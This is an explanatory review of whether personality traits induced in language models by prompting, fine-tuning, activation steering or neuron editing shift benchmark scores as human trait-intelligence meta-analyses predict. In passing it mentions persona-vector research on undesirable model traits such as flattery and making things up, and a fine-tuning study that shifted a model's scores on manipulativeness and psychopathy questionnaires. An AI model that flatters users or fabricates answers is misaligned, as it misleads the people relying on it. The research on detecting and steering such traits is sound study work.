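# Do Personality Traits Affect Language Models' Thinking as They Do People's?

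## What does it mean to say that a language model has a personality trait?

Psychologists define a personality trait as a lasting tendency in how someone thinks, feels and behaves. Some traits are linked to modest differences in how well people reason, learn or stay focused on a task. A consistent link of this kind is called a trait-cognition relationship. Since 2022, researchers have given personality questionnaires to language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, and have found several ways to make a single model behave as if it were high or low on a trait. A few have also checked whether the model's test scores then change in the direction that the findings in people would predict.

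The word "trait" comes from the study of people, and some of what it implies carries over to software badly.

### Traits in people

Noba's online textbook chapter *Personality Traits*, by Diener and Lucas, gives three criteria for a trait. People must show it with some consistency across situations, so someone who is talkative at home tends to be talkative at work. It must be fairly stable, so the same person is still talkative ten years later. People must also differ in it. Walking on two feet is not a trait, because nearly everyone does it. Traits are a matter of degree. Most people fall in the middle of the scale for extraversion, and "introvert" and "extravert" are loose names for its two ends.

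Psychologists once disagreed sharply about how consistent people are. In 1968 Walter Mischel argued that a child who cheats on school tests may follow every rule in a game, and that broad traits such as honesty might be an illusion of the observer. The field settled on the compromise that a trait is a fair guide to how a person acts on average but a poor guide to what they will do on a single occasion. Fleeson and Law (2015), in *Trait Enactments as Density Distributions*, likewise start from the facts that people's averages are highly consistent and that each person varies a surprising amount from moment to moment. A single reply from a chatbot is a similarly poor guide to its traits.

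The usual set of traits is the Big Five. It grew out of a search through the dictionary, where Gordon Allport and Henry Odbert in 1936 began with almost 18,000 words for describing people. Later researchers used factor analysis, a statistical technique that groups descriptions by how strongly they go together, and arrived at five broad dimensions:

- People high in openness are curious, imaginative and drawn to new ideas, while people low in it are conventional and down-to-earth, with narrower interests.
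- People high in conscientiousness are organised, hardworking and punctual, while people low in it are careless and would rather act on the spur of the moment than plan.
- People high in extraversion are talkative, active and fond of company, while people low in it are reserved and prefer a quiet evening with a book.
- People high in agreeableness are good-natured, forgiving and helpful (and sometimes gullible), while people low in it are irritable, uncooperative and quick to assert their own rights.
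- People high in neuroticism worry a lot and often feel anger or sadness, while people low in it are calm and hard to upset.

A person's score on one of these traits reveals little about their scores on the other four. Psychologists mostly measure the traits by self-report, using a person's own answers to a questionnaire. One short form has twenty statements, four per trait, which people rate from 1 (very inaccurate) to 5 (very accurate). Some statements describe the opposite of the trait, so their ratings are reversed. For extraversion, the scorer counts the rating for "Am the life of the party" as it stands but subtracts the rating for "Don't talk a lot" from 6, so a 2 becomes a 4. The reversed statements also help identify anyone who gives every statement the same rating, which matters a good deal for language models.

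### How strong is a link?

Psychologists usually express the link between a trait and anything else as a correlation coefficient, written r, which runs from −1 to +1. A positive value means that the two things tend to rise together, a negative value means that one tends to fall as the other rises, and zero means that there is neither tendency. Among adults in the United States, height and weight correlate at about .44, a figure that *Evaluating Effect Size in Psychological Research* (Funder and Ozer, 2019) offers as a benchmark. Taller people tend to be heavier, but exceptions are common.

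Correlations in psychology are mostly weaker than that. Funder and Ozer call .10 small, .20 medium and .30 large, and they suspect that a reported value of .40 or more is usually a gross overestimate. They illustrate such numbers with an example in which 100 patients take a drug, 100 do not, and half of the 200 recover. If r = .20, 60 of the treated patients recover and 40 of the untreated. That benefit is well worth having, but knowing whether a patient took the drug would still be a bad basis for predicting whether that patient recovers.

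A human correlation of this sort is calculated across many people. Most of the experiments on models instead measure the difference between one model's test scores with the trait turned up and with it turned down. We can therefore check whether the human and model results point in the same direction, but we can't directly compare their sizes.

### What there is to change in a language model

A language model is a very large mathematical function that predicts text. Its input is a stretch of text cut into tokens (words or pieces of words), and its output is a probability for every token that might come next. In the notation of Ye, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Large language model psychometrics*, a review of psychological testing on such models, the function is

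P(x_t | x_<t) = f(x_<t; θ)

where x_t is the next token, x_<t is all the text before it, and θ stands for the model's weights, the billions of adjustable numbers that training has fixed. To write a reply, the software picks a token, adds it to the text and runs the function again. If it always picks the likeliest token, the same question should get the same reply each time. If it samples from the probabilities, replies vary from run to run, and a single answer to a single questionnaire item may be a fluke.

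In pretraining, the developer runs the model over an enormous collection of books, articles and web pages, adjusting the weights so that it gets better at predicting each next token. Post-training then turns the model into an assistant, using a much smaller set of human-made examples and human ratings of its replies. This second stage affects how the model scores on personality questionnaires. Ye and colleagues report that recent models consistently score high on openness and agreeableness and low on neuroticism, which they attribute to training that favours safe and helpful answers. The baseline (the model with no trait induced) therefore already has a personality profile, and a researcher who wants to raise its agreeableness may have little room to do so.

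A language model converts its input text into long lists of numbers, which pass through a stack of layers before the model produces its output. Each layer uses its weights to combine the numbers from the layer below into a new list. These intermediate numbers are called activations, and researchers often call a single position in such a list a neuron. The model computes new activations for every text, using the same weights from one conversation to the next. Trait induction is any intervention meant to make a model behave as if it were high or low on a trait. It can change the input through a prompt, the weights through fine-tuning (further training on a small chosen set of examples), or the activations through activation steering while the model runs.

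Ye and colleagues use a deliberately minimal definition of a trait, as a systematic pattern in a model's responses that psychological instruments can measure. They make no claim about any inner state behind it. That seems the right place to start, and the textbook criteria for a trait still partly apply. Models from different generations and training methods differ in their profiles. A model is also stable over time if nobody changes its weights, though this is rather trivial. Consistency across situations is harder to establish, because the same model can show different traits when the topic changes or when a developer rewrites its standing instructions. Psychologists distinguish traits from states, which are temporary conditions, and a curiosity that disappears when one line of the prompt is removed looks more like a state. Researchers still call it an induced trait, which does no harm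 as long as nobody assumes it is permanent.

### Sounding curious and solving problems

Suppose a researcher steers a model towards high openness and gives it a word problem about train fares. The steering might change only the manner of the reply, so that the model expresses delight at the puzzle and adds an analogy but gives the same answer as the baseline. Or it might change which problems the model can solve, for example by leading it to try a second method, find an error in the first, and reach a correct answer that the baseline missed. *A Systematic Analysis of the Impact of Persona Steering on LLM Capabilities* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) investigates which of these happens.

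Researchers test this with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. A model's score is usually the share of tasks it gets right. Chen and colleagues used six benchmarks. GSM8K consists of arithmetic word problems, BBH and MuSR require reasoning in several steps, MMLU-Pro and GPQA require expert knowledge, and IFEval requires following instructions exactly. Scores can vary widely between models. With no trait induced, Llama-3-8B, which has eight billion weights, solved 72% of the GSM8K problems, while the smallest model in the study, with half a billion weights, solved 14%.

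Benchmarks are cruder than psychological tests. Ye and colleagues point out that psychologists try to define an ability and then show that their test measures it, whereas benchmark makers mostly want to rank models on a task. A high score may also reflect test items that were already in the training text. Benchmarks also don't cleanly separate manner from ability. GSM8K scores only the final number, so a charming reply gets no extra credit, but odd formatting can keep the scoring program from finding a correct answer. Chen and colleagues loosened their rule for extracting answers for this reason. IFEval checks whether a reply follows instructions about things like length and format, so its score partly measures manner and could rise from a change in style with no change in reasoning.

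### Three claims

"This model is high in openness" can mean three different things, and people often slide from one to another.

Saying that a language model has a trait such as openness can mean that its answers to a questionnaire add up to a high openness score. It can also mean that the model behaves as a curious person would in ordinary conversations and tasks, for example by making unusual suggestions and asking unprompted questions. Or it can mean that inducing the trait changes how many problems the model gets right. In testing people, psychologists have long kept this kind of performance separate from self-description and behaviour. Personality tests measure what a person typically does and have no correct answers, while cognitive tests measure speed and accuracy, and higher scores are better.

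Evidence for one of these claims is weak evidence for the next. Ye and colleagues report that questionnaires measuring a model's values (what it treats as important, as distinct from its traits) often give results that differ from what the model does in open-ended exchanges. The same may be true of traits. Behaviour is also weak evidence about performance, since a model could express worry in every sentence and still add correctly. If its arithmetic does get worse after a researcher steers it towards high neuroticism, the result resembles a nervous student's mistakes in an exam, but it might equally come from general damage to the model. Pushing many neurons away from their usual values can spoil a calculation even if those neurons have nothing to do with worry.

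### From questionnaires to neurons

The first studies were about how models describe themselves and how to change those descriptions. *Evaluating and Inducing Personality in Pre-trained Language Models* (Jiang, Xu and colleagues, 2022) turned standard questionnaire statements into multiple-choice items and compared the models' answers with those of 619,150 people. It measured both the average score for each trait and the spread of the answers, because a model with a real tendency should answer related items alike. The spread is more revealing. BART, an early model, averaged 3.00 for openness on the five-point scale, close to the human average of 3.44, but its standard deviation was 2.00, which is possible only if half of its scores were 1 and half were 5. A model that picks the same extreme option for every statement, reversed or not, gets this result.

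In a 2023 revision, Jiang and colleagues concluded that two newer models, Alpaca and GPT-3.5, had reached human-level consistency on all five traits. Their figures support this for Alpaca but not for GPT-3.5, which had a wider spread than people on all five traits. On openness, for example, its spread was 1.76, against 1.06 in people.

In *Identifying and Manipulating the Personality Traits of Language Models*, Caron and Srivastava (2022) gave a 50-item questionnaire to BERT and GPT-2, models from 2018 and 2019 that could only fill in or continue a text. They turned the item "I am the life of the party" into a sentence with a gap, and took as the answer whichever word from "never" to "always" the model gave the highest probability. Then they placed a statement such as "I am always the life of the party" before the questionnaire and measured how far the scores moved. The expected and observed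 shifts correlated at .40 for BERT and .54 for GPT-2. However, a model might produce such a shift by copying "always" from the statement into its answer to the same item. When Caron and Srivastava corrected for this, the average correlations were .25 and .40. They wrote that they did not assume the models were like people, and were studying how a model's personality might appear to a human observer.

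These results come from models that are now several generations old, and researchers no longer doubt that a few words of context can change a model's questionnaire answers. They now study what else changes, and how to intervene without altering the prompt. In 2025 Deng and colleagues published a method that finds neurons whose activity differs between text high in a trait and text low in it, and then adjusts those neurons while the model runs. In April 2026 Chen and colleagues applied it to eight small open models, from half a billion to 14 billion weights, and tested the performance claim on the six benchmarks. They report that the effects were in the direction human research predicts in 14 of 19 comparisons.

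## How are personality and thinking related in people?

Chen and colleagues counted matches against an existing list of what to expect from people. A match is stronger evidence when the expectation is well supported. People high in openness tend to score somewhat higher on intelligence tests, and people high in neuroticism tend to score slightly lower. For conscientiousness, agreeableness and extraversion, the average correlations are so close to zero that they give little basis for predicting a direction.

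### Two large meta-analyses

A single study seldom gives a precise estimate of how personality and intelligence are related. If the true correlation is .17, a study of 200 people could easily find one anywhere between about .03 and .30 by chance. Psychologists therefore rely on meta-analysis, which averages the results of many studies.

*Personality and Intelligence* (Anglim, Dunlop and colleagues, 2022) combined 272 samples totaling 162,636 people. It included only studies in which people described themselves on one of four established personality questionnaires and took an objective test of a broad range of mental abilities, rather than rating their own intelligence. The team also wrote to researchers about 198 articles that had measured both personality and intelligence without reporting how the two correlated, because a meta-analysis of published correlations alone can miss weak ones.

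Stanek and Ones (2023), in *Intelligence-Personality Relations*, covered a much wider range, with 79 personality traits and 97 mental abilities. According to a University of Minnesota *Research Brief*, their data came from more than 1,300 studies and over two million people in 50 countries, and included test manuals, military databases and private company records. To combine the data, they had to group many questionnaires under common headings. Anglim and colleagues had criticized an earlier thesis by Stanek for doing the same, since scales grouped under one name may measure different things.

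Both teams distinguish several kinds of ability. General ability is whatever makes people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on very different ones. Fluid ability is skill at solving unfamiliar problems, such as finding the missing shape in a pattern. Crystallised ability is knowledge a person has built up, such as vocabulary. The average correlations are as follows.

| Trait | General ability, Anglim and colleagues | General ability, Stanek and Ones | Fluid ability, Anglim and colleagues | Fluid ability, Stanek and Ones | Crystallised ability, Anglim and colleagues |
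|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | .17 | .21 | .17 | .07 | .25 |
| Neuroticism | −.08 | −.07 | −.10 | −.08 | −.08 |
| Conscientiousness | −.02 | .01 | −.01 | −.11 | −.02 |
| Agreeableness | .00 | −.01 | .04 | −.04 | .02 |
| Extraversion | −.01 | −.01 | .01 | .01 | −.04 |

The teams agree closely about general ability but much less about fluid ability, where they even disagree on whether the correlation with agreeableness is positive or negative. The gap for openness seems to depend on the type of test. Stanek and Ones found that openness correlated .24 with tests of step-by-step reasoning from given rules and .16 with tests of finding the rule behind a set of examples. The .07 correlation comes from studies that measured fluid ability more broadly. All three correlations are positive, but a prediction about "reasoning" in general could be wrong about the size by a factor of three.

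People often quote the results of Anglim and colleagues as .20 for openness and −.09 for neuroticism. Those figures are in the paper, but they are estimates of what the correlation would be if nobody's score contained any measurement error. Someone who takes the same questionnaire twice gets slightly different scores, and this noise weakens every correlation. The standard correction divides by the reliability of the two measures, where a reliability of 1 means no noise:

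corrected r = observed r / √(reliability of questionnaire × reliability of test)

Anglim and colleagues used average reliabilities of .85 for the questionnaires and .88 for the intelligence tests. Correcting for unreliability means dividing each observed correlation by .86, the square root of the product of these two figures. This changes the correlation for openness from .17 to about .20 and the one for neuroticism from −.08 to −.09. Stanek and Ones' corrected values are .26 for openness and −.08 for neuroticism. Correlations in the rest of this section are observed values unless labeled as corrected.

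The correlations also vary considerably around these averages. Openness correlated with intelligence at .27 in studies that used the Wechsler scale, a long and thorough intelligence test, but at .11 in those that used the short Wonderlic test. The correlation was .18 when little depended on the result and only .06 when much did, mostly among job applicants, who have reason to describe themselves favourably. Stanek and Ones estimate that 80% of the true correlations for openness lie between .11 and .42, so openness is reliably linked to higher intelligence. Their range for neuroticism is −.20 to .04, so the link is probably absent in some groups of people.

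### What a correlation of .20 means for two groups

Suppose openness and IQ correlate at .20 among 200 people, and a psychologist splits them into the 100 most open and the 100 least open. Test makers scale IQ so that the average is 100 and about two-thirds of people score between 85 and 115. If both measures follow the usual bell curve, the more open group will average about 102.4 and the less open group about 97.6. Roughly 56 people in the more open group will score above 100, compared with roughly 44 in the less open group.

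This contrast is smaller than the 60 and 40 in Funder and Ozer's drug example, although the correlation is the same. Patients either took the drug or didn't, but openness varies by degree, so splitting people at the middle groups the slightly curious with the very curious.

A large study can easily detect a gap of nearly five IQ points, but a gap that size is almost useless for judging an individual. For neuroticism, with a correlation of −.09, the gap would be about two points. If inducing a trait changed a language model's score by a similarly small amount, a benchmark with a few hundred questions might well fail to detect it.

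### One trait, several directions

Each of the Big Five covers several narrower traits, called facets. Two people can get the same extraversion score, one for being bossy and the other for loving parties. Anglim and colleagues found that the facets together explain more than twice as much of the variation in intelligence as the five broad traits do, partly because facets of the same trait can relate to intelligence in opposite directions and cancel out when combined into one score.

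The correlations between facets of openness and general ability differ more in strength than in direction. On the NEO inventory, the questionnaire used in most of the studies that Anglim and colleagues analyzed, general ability correlated at .25 with openness to ideas, .13 with openness to fantasy, and only .06 with openness to art and with openness to feelings. This suggests that the link between openness and ability is mainly a link with intellectual curiosity. A person who is easily moved by music but has no interest in puzzles may also score high on openness, but these results give little reason to expect that person to reason well.

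Psychologists disagree about why curiosity correlates with ability. Investment theory holds that curious people put more effort into learning and so gradually know more. Alternatively, able people may come to enjoy thinking because they are good at it. If investment were the main cause, openness to ideas should correlate more strongly with crystallised than with fluid ability, but the correlations were nearly equal, at .27 and .25. Neither explanation clearly implies that making someone more curious for an afternoon would raise their test score. Extra effort at learning takes years to build ability, and if ability produces the interest, changing the interest need not change the ability.

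All the facets of neuroticism correlate negatively with cognitive ability. In Anglim and colleagues' data, the correlations range from −.02 for impulsiveness to −.09 for anxiety. Stanek and Ones report −.06 for anxiety, −.14 for depression and −.24 for an uneven temper.

For the remaining traits, the direction depends on the facet and often on the study:

- Within conscientiousness, Stanek and Ones report .27 for industriousness and −.04 for orderliness. Anglim and colleagues, using a questionnaire that separates the same two parts, found −.06 and −.07, though from only ten samples.
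- Within agreeableness, Stanek and Ones report .21 for compassion and −.10 for modesty.
- Within extraversion, Anglim and colleagues found .04 for assertiveness and −.08 for gregariousness. Stanek and Ones, however, report a positive figure for sociability, .08 with general ability, and a negative one, −.07, with fluid ability.

Some of this disagreement may come from Project Talent, a survey of American high school students that is by far the largest study in Stanek and Ones' collection. In *Intelligence-Personality Relations Excluding Project Talent*, they repeated their analyses without it and report that most results did not change substantially, but those that did tended to become weaker. In their book, *Of Anchors & Sails*, they say that Project Talent accounts for almost all of the positive links between liking order and having acquired knowledge. The figure for that facet is therefore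 a poor basis for a prediction about language models.

This complicates comparisons between models and people. A prompt asking a model to be extraverted will probably make it bold, energetic and chatty at once. A researcher could then attribute a rise in its scores to assertiveness or a fall to gregariousness, so either result could be made to fit the findings in people. The comparison is a test only if the researcher commits to a prediction beforehand, and for extraversion it is hard to know what to predict.

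### Ability and achievement

Conscientious people tend to do well at school and at work, but conscientiousness predicts grades far better than it predicts intelligence scores. The usual evidence on school performance is a 2009 meta-analysis by Arthur Poropat, which Anglim and colleagues cite when they describe conscientiousness as a separate route to success through diligent effort. In their own data, the correlation between conscientiousness and general ability is −.02.

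The difference makes sense given what each measures. People taking an intelligence test all try their best at the same problems in one sitting. A grade reflects months of homework, revision and deadlines, so a clever pupil who never hands anything in will get a bad one. Conscientiousness matters most for this kind of work, which pupils do largely unsupervised.

Anglim and colleagues found no sign that conscientious people do better on intelligence tests, even on tests of crystallised ability. This is puzzling because education raises intelligence and conscientious people apply themselves to their education, so they should pull ahead over the years. A common explanation is that less able people compensate by becoming more organised, which would hide any benefit of conscientiousness to intelligence. If so, the slightly negative correlations for orderliness are no reason to think that becoming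 tidier makes anyone worse at reasoning.

Some specific skills are exceptions. In *Of Anchors & Sails*, Stanek and Ones report that conscientiousness has a corrected correlation of .25 with number facility, which is speed and accuracy in simple arithmetic, but −.17 with knowledge of mathematics. Human evidence could therefore support predicting that a conscientious model will do either better or worse at "maths".

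Most benchmarks in the work on language models consist of separate questions, so they are more like an intelligence test or an exam than a year of schoolwork. The strong finding about conscientiousness in people concerns sustained work, so it would apply more naturally to long tasks in which a model can skip steps, lose track of its instructions or stop too early.

### A theory of what each trait is for

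Correlations show the direction of a relationship but don't explain it. For an explanation, studies of language models often turn to Cybernetic Big Five Theory, which the psychologist Colin DeYoung published in 2015. Cybernetics is the study of systems that use feedback to reach a goal. A thermostat, for example, compares a room's temperature with its setting and turns the heating on or off. DeYoung treats a person as a much more complicated system of this kind. People adopt goals, choose actions, see what happens and adjust, and they differ in how the parts of this cycle work. Each of the Big Five traits describes one such difference.

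- Openness is the tendency to explore information, by looking for patterns and playing with ideas. This is the trait with the most direct bearing on reasoning.
- Conscientiousness is the tendency to protect long-term goals and rules from distractions and impulses, which should help with tasks that need persistence or exact compliance.
- Extraversion is sensitivity to rewards and energy in pursuing them. It has no obvious bearing on whether someone can solve a logic problem.
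- Agreeableness is the tendency to fit one's own goals and plans together with those of other people, so it should matter for social tasks more than for solitary ones.
- Neuroticism is the strength of a person's defensive reactions to threat and uncertainty. These reactions can interrupt whatever the person was doing.

The theory fits the broad pattern of the human data. Openness has the strongest link with intelligence, extraversion and agreeableness have almost none, and conscientiousness correlates with grades. But the theory and the data agree about openness partly because of how it is defined. DeYoung regards intelligence as a component of openness, and the questionnaire he and his colleagues developed in 2007 includes items on which people rate their own intellect. Openness correlates with intelligence at .25 on that questionnaire, compared with .16 on the NEO, which leaves such items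 out.

The theory can also be made to fit results after the fact. In *Of Anchors & Sails*, Stanek and Ones use a cybernetic account of their own to explain why orderly people sometimes score lower, suggesting that someone who feels compelled to clean the desk before starting an important task is managing their goals badly. That is plausible, but less able people may instead rely on order to cope, which would produce the same correlation. Cybernetic Big Five Theory is a sensible way to organise the findings and a reasonable source of hypotheses about which tasks a trait should affect. However, it doesn't give the size of any effect, and the correlations in these meta-analyses can't show that its mechanisms are right.

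### From worry to wrong answers

Attentional Control Theory is narrower and offers a more definite mechanism. Michael Eysenck and colleagues published it in 2007 to explain how anxiety affects thinking. It relies on working memory, which holds a small amount of information for a few seconds while a person works with it. For example, to multiply 47 by 6 in your head, you might work out that 40 times 6 is 240, remember that while you work out that 7 times 6 is 42, and then add the two.

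An anxious person taking a test starts to worry, perhaps about failing or running out of time. These thoughts take up some of the workspace, so the person may forget the 240 before it is needed. Anxiety also makes attention depend less on the person's goal and more on whatever seems threatening or striking, which makes it harder to ignore distractions and to switch between parts of a task. Eysenck and colleagues add that people can often compensate by trying harder or taking longer. Anxiety should therefore reduce efficiency before it reduces accuracy, and cause wrong answers mainly when the task leaves no spare capacity.

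If this were the main reason for the link between neuroticism and lower test scores, neuroticism should correlate clearly with working memory. In *Personality-Intelligence Relations* (2023), Stanek and Ones report a correlation of only −.04 across 38 samples. For control of attention it is −.05, and studies vary so much that the true figure could be positive in some groups. Both correlations are weaker than the one between neuroticism and general ability, which they are supposed to explain. The evidence is better for the anxious, discouraged withdrawal that forms part of neuroticism, which correlates with working memory at −.11.

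Neuroticism is a lasting tendency, though, and the theory is about anxiety that interferes with a task as someone does it. Fear of tests is closer to what the theory describes. Stanek and Ones report that it correlates at −.18 with general ability and −.23 with fluid ability, though the second figure comes from just seven samples. These correlations are fairly large for this field, but they don't show whether the fear or the poor performance comes first, since people who have often done badly on tests have good reason to fear them.

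Anglim and colleagues doubt that nerves during testing explain their result for neuroticism. Most of the people in their data had nothing to lose by doing badly, and the correlation was no stronger when the stakes were high (−.05, against −.08 when they were low). I would be cautious about this comparison, because only 11 samples were high-stakes and job applicants may hide their worries on a questionnaire. There are other good explanations. Intelligence may help people to handle stress or avoid money troubles, and illness can both raise neuroticism and impair thinking. In samples with an average age over 60, where illness is more common, the correlation was −.24.

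The idea that worry fills working memory is credible for people who are anxious while they work, but these meta-analyses give it only modest support as an explanation of why neurotic people score lower in general. If a language model did worse when a researcher made it neurotic, the effect would go in the same direction as in people, but it would not show that worry had filled anything like a working memory.

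### What to expect from a model

The table lists the predictions about test scores that follow from the human findings. The sizes in it are observed correlations with general ability from the two meta-analyses. Because they come from comparing people with one another, they are a guide only to the direction of an effect. Extraversion is the least useful trait for this comparison because its average correlation is near zero and researchers disagree even about whether its facets correlate positively or negatively with ability.

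| Trait, when high | Predicted effect on test scores | Size in people | Certainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | Higher | .17 to .21 | Good for the direction. The link is strongest for intellectual curiosity and weak for love of art. |
| Neuroticism | Lower | −.08 to −.07 | Fair. The direction is steady across facets, but the effect is small and its cause uncertain. |
| Conscientiousness | No clear prediction for tests of ability, higher for grades and sustained work | −.02 to .01 | Poor for ability, good for grades. Meta-analyses disagree about industriousness. |
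| Agreeableness | No clear prediction | −.01 to .00 | Poor. Compassion and modesty point in opposite directions. |
| Extraversion | No clear prediction | −.01 | Very poor. The sign for sociability changes with the meta-analysis and the type of test. |

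## How is a trait put into a model?

To test these predictions, researchers need two versions of the same model that differ in one trait and, ideally, in nothing else. They can create these versions by changing the prompt, the weights or the activations. Each method also changes things other than the trait, and those changes can affect test scores too.

### Prompting

The simplest method is to describe the trait in the text that the model reads before the task. In *Neuron-based Personality Trait Induction in Large Language Models*, Deng, Tang and colleagues (2024) compared two such prompts with their own method. One prompt used a single adjective, telling the model that it was an "extraverted" person. The other used a detailed description of such a person, written by ChatGPT. A researcher can instead show the model a few replies by extraverts, so that it continues in the same manner. In each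 case, the added text makes the model more likely to produce words that a lively talker would use.

Prompting takes little effort and works well for changing a model's style. Bas and Novak (2025), in *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, had GPT-4.1 rate how strongly replies showed a requested personality trait. Replies from a prompted Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, averaged 87.9 out of 100.

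The effect of a prompt can vary a good deal with its wording. A model may also follow the prompt by imitating what people write about such characters. A model told that it is a nervous student may make mistakes because nervous students in stories make them. The extra text could also affect the score, whatever it describes. A prompt of the same length about something irrelevant, such as the person's home town, would help to check for that.

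### Fine-tuning

In supervised fine-tuning, the researcher collects text that shows the trait and adjusts the weights to make that text more probable. Training reduces the loss

loss = −Σ log P(x_t | x_<t; θ)

which adds up, over all the tokens in the examples, how improbable the model found each one. Suppose an example contains "I love parties" and the model gives "love" a probability of 10% after "I". That token contributes 2.30 to the loss. If training raises the probability to 50%, the contribution falls to 0.69.

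Deng and colleagues used LoRA, a low-compute form of fine-tuning that leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small addition to them. LoRA replaces an original table of weights, W, with W + BA, where B and A are two thin tables. If W is 4,096 by 4,096, it has almost 17 million entries, while B and A together would have about 65,000 in their setting.

Preference optimisation uses pairs of replies to the same question, one preferred and one rejected. To make a model introverted, the preferred reply might turn down a party invitation and the rejected one accept it. The usual version, direct preference optimisation, reduces

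loss = −log σ(β[log(P_new(a)/P_old(a)) − log(P_new(b)/P_old(b))])

Here, a is the preferred reply, b is the rejected one, P_old is the probability under the original model and P_new is the probability under the model in training. The function σ converts any number to one between 0 and 1, and β controls how strongly the new model is held to the original. The loss falls when a gains probability relative to b. This method gives the model text to avoid as well as text to imitate, while supervised fine-tuning gives it only text to imitate. Deng and colleagues cite a study in which Li and colleagues trained Llama 2 this way on answers to a Big Five questionnaire. The model's results also improved on a separate questionnaire about narcissism, manipulativeness and psychopathy.

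Fine-tuning needs computing time and suitable text, such as BIG5-CHAT, a collection of dialogues labelled high or low on each trait. It also teaches the model whatever else the examples have in common. If the high-openness dialogues are longer and better argued, the model may learn to write that way, and its test scores could rise for that reason. In *Linear Personality Probing and Steering in LLMs*, Frising and Balcells (2025) consider fine-tuning more reliable than steering for broad changes, but they cite evidence that training on a narrow task can change a model's behaviour far outside it. In *Personality as a Probe for LLM Evaluation*, Handa, Wu and colleagues (2025) compare fine-tuning with steering and with putting examples in the prompt.

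### Adding a direction to the activations

Activation steering treats the list of activations at one layer as a point in space. If curious and incurious replies produce activations in different regions of that space, a researcher can find the direction from one region to the other and shift the model's activations along it.

In 2025 Runjin Chen, Andy Arditi and colleagues published a recipe for this under the name persona vectors, and applied it to a few undesirable traits such as flattery and making things up. Bas and Novak followed the recipe for 50 behaviours, including the Big Five. For each behaviour they wrote five prompts that called for it and five that called for its opposite or for something neutral. They paired every prompt with 20 questions and recorded the activations of Llama 3.1 8B at layer 15. The steering vector v is the average for the first group minus the average for the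 second:

v = mean(high) − mean(low)

While the model writes a reply, the software adds a multiple of this vector to the activation h:

h′ = h + αv

Suppose that an activation has three numbers instead of the 4,096 in Llama 3.1 8B. Two high-openness replies give (4, 2, 5) and (6, 0, 3), with an average of (5, 1, 4). Two low-openness replies give (1, 1, 0) and (3, 1, 0), with an average of (2, 1, 0). The difference between the averages is v = (3, 0, 4). If a new question produces h = (2, 3, 1), adding αv gives (5, 3, 5) for α = 1, (−1, 3, −3) for α = −1, and (32, 3, 41) for α = 10. At α = 10, the activation mostly reflects the trait rather than what the model had computed about the question.

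The vector in this example has a length of √(3² + 0² + 4²) = 5. In *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering*, Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues (2026) divide each vector by its length and then set the strength in proportion to the size of the activation. Other researchers do neither, so a strength of 2 may push the model much harder in one study than in another.

A mean difference captures everything that differs between the two sets of examples. If the high-openness examples are mostly about art and the low-openness ones about office routine, a researcher could steer the model towards art instead of openness. Xenos and colleagues tested this problem with ten concepts from a steering benchmark by taking about 90% of the examples from one group of topics. The resulting directions pointed largely towards the topic, and the steering score fell by 46%, from 0.565 to 0.306 out of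 a maximum of 2.

A direction can also be good for detecting a trait but poor for changing it. Frising and Balcells had Llama 3.3 70B answer a 50-item Big Five questionnaire in the role of 406 fictional characters, including Tony Soprano and Hermione Granger. This gave each character a score on every trait. They then recorded the model's activations as it responded to ordinary questions in each role, and used linear regression to find the direction w that best predicts the score s from the activation a:

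s = w · a + b

These directions worked well as detectors, cleanly separating adjectives that psychologists associate with the high end of a trait from those for the low end. Steering with them was less successful. When the model had to choose the five statements out of ten that suited it best, stronger steering moved its choices from introverted to extraverted. But if the prompt also described an extravert, steering had no observable effect, and replies to open-ended questions hardly changed.

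Detecting a trait only requires activity that varies with it, but changing the output requires a direction that later layers use. Steering may also have been weak partly because Frising and Balcells added the direction only at the last token of the input. Xenos and colleagues added theirs at every token of the reply and got clearer effects in open-ended answers. Plain mean-difference steering raised the average Big Five rating of Llama 3.1 8B from 66.9 to 75.2 out of 100, the same as prompting did.

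### Raising and suppressing neurons

Deng and colleagues' method, Neuron-based Personality Trait Induction (NPTI), works on individual neurons. To find them, the researchers wrote about 36,000 questions for each trait, many of them about dilemmas and difficult choices. The model answered in character, once from a description of a person high in the trait and once from a description of a person low in it. For each neuron, Deng and colleagues then calculated the share of generated tokens on which its value was above zero, and subtracted:

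δ = Pr(active | high) − Pr(active | low)

A neuron that is active on 40% of the tokens in extraverted answers and 25% of those in introverted ones has a δ of 15 percentage points. Neurons with a δ above 10 points form the high set, and those with a δ below −10 form the low set. In Llama-3-8B, the method found around 20,000 neurons for a trait, out of roughly 459,000 of this type.

To make the model extraverted, the software changes each neuron's value n as follows:

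- In the high set, n becomes n + γ · a₉₅ · f(δ). Here a₉₅ is a value that the neuron normally exceeds only 5% of the time, f(δ) is a weight that grows with δ, and γ is the overall strength, which Deng and colleagues set at 1.4.
- In the low set, n becomes the smaller of n and 0, which switches off any neuron that was active.
- All other neurons keep their values.

For example, if a₉₅ is 3 and the weight is 0.5, the software adds 1.4 × 3 × 0.5 = 2.1. To make the model introverted, the software swaps the two sets.

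The prompt is the same in every condition, so differences between prompts can't explain differences in the results. However, the method finds its neurons by comparing text that the model wrote under different prompts, so it may select neurons linked to extraverts' vocabulary along with any that influence decisions. Many of the neurons must also have other functions, since one that is active on a quarter of the tokens in introverted answers can hardly be specific to extraversion.

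### Features from a sparse autoencoder

A sparse autoencoder is a tool for splitting a model's activity into more specific parts. It is a small separate network that converts an activation z into a much longer list f, in which most entries are zero, and then tries to rebuild z from f:

f = σ(zW_enc + b_enc)

ẑ = fW_dec + b_dec

Here σ is a function that can set entries to zero, and the W and b terms are learned weights. Training reduces the squared error between z and ẑ plus a penalty on the total size of the entries in f. The penalty makes the autoencoder describe each activation with only a few entries, called features, which often stand for something recognisable.

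In *Mechanistic Knobs in LLMs*, Zhang, Wang and Su (2026) looked for personality features in an 8-billion-weight model. They used pairs of sentences that described opposite behaviours in the same situation with the same grammar, and kept the features that were active much more often for one behaviour than for its opposite. They then steered the model with each of these features at a range of strengths and kept those that shifted its answers steadily. The steering vector is the feature's row of W_dec, multiplied by the feature's highest recorded activation and by a chosen strength.

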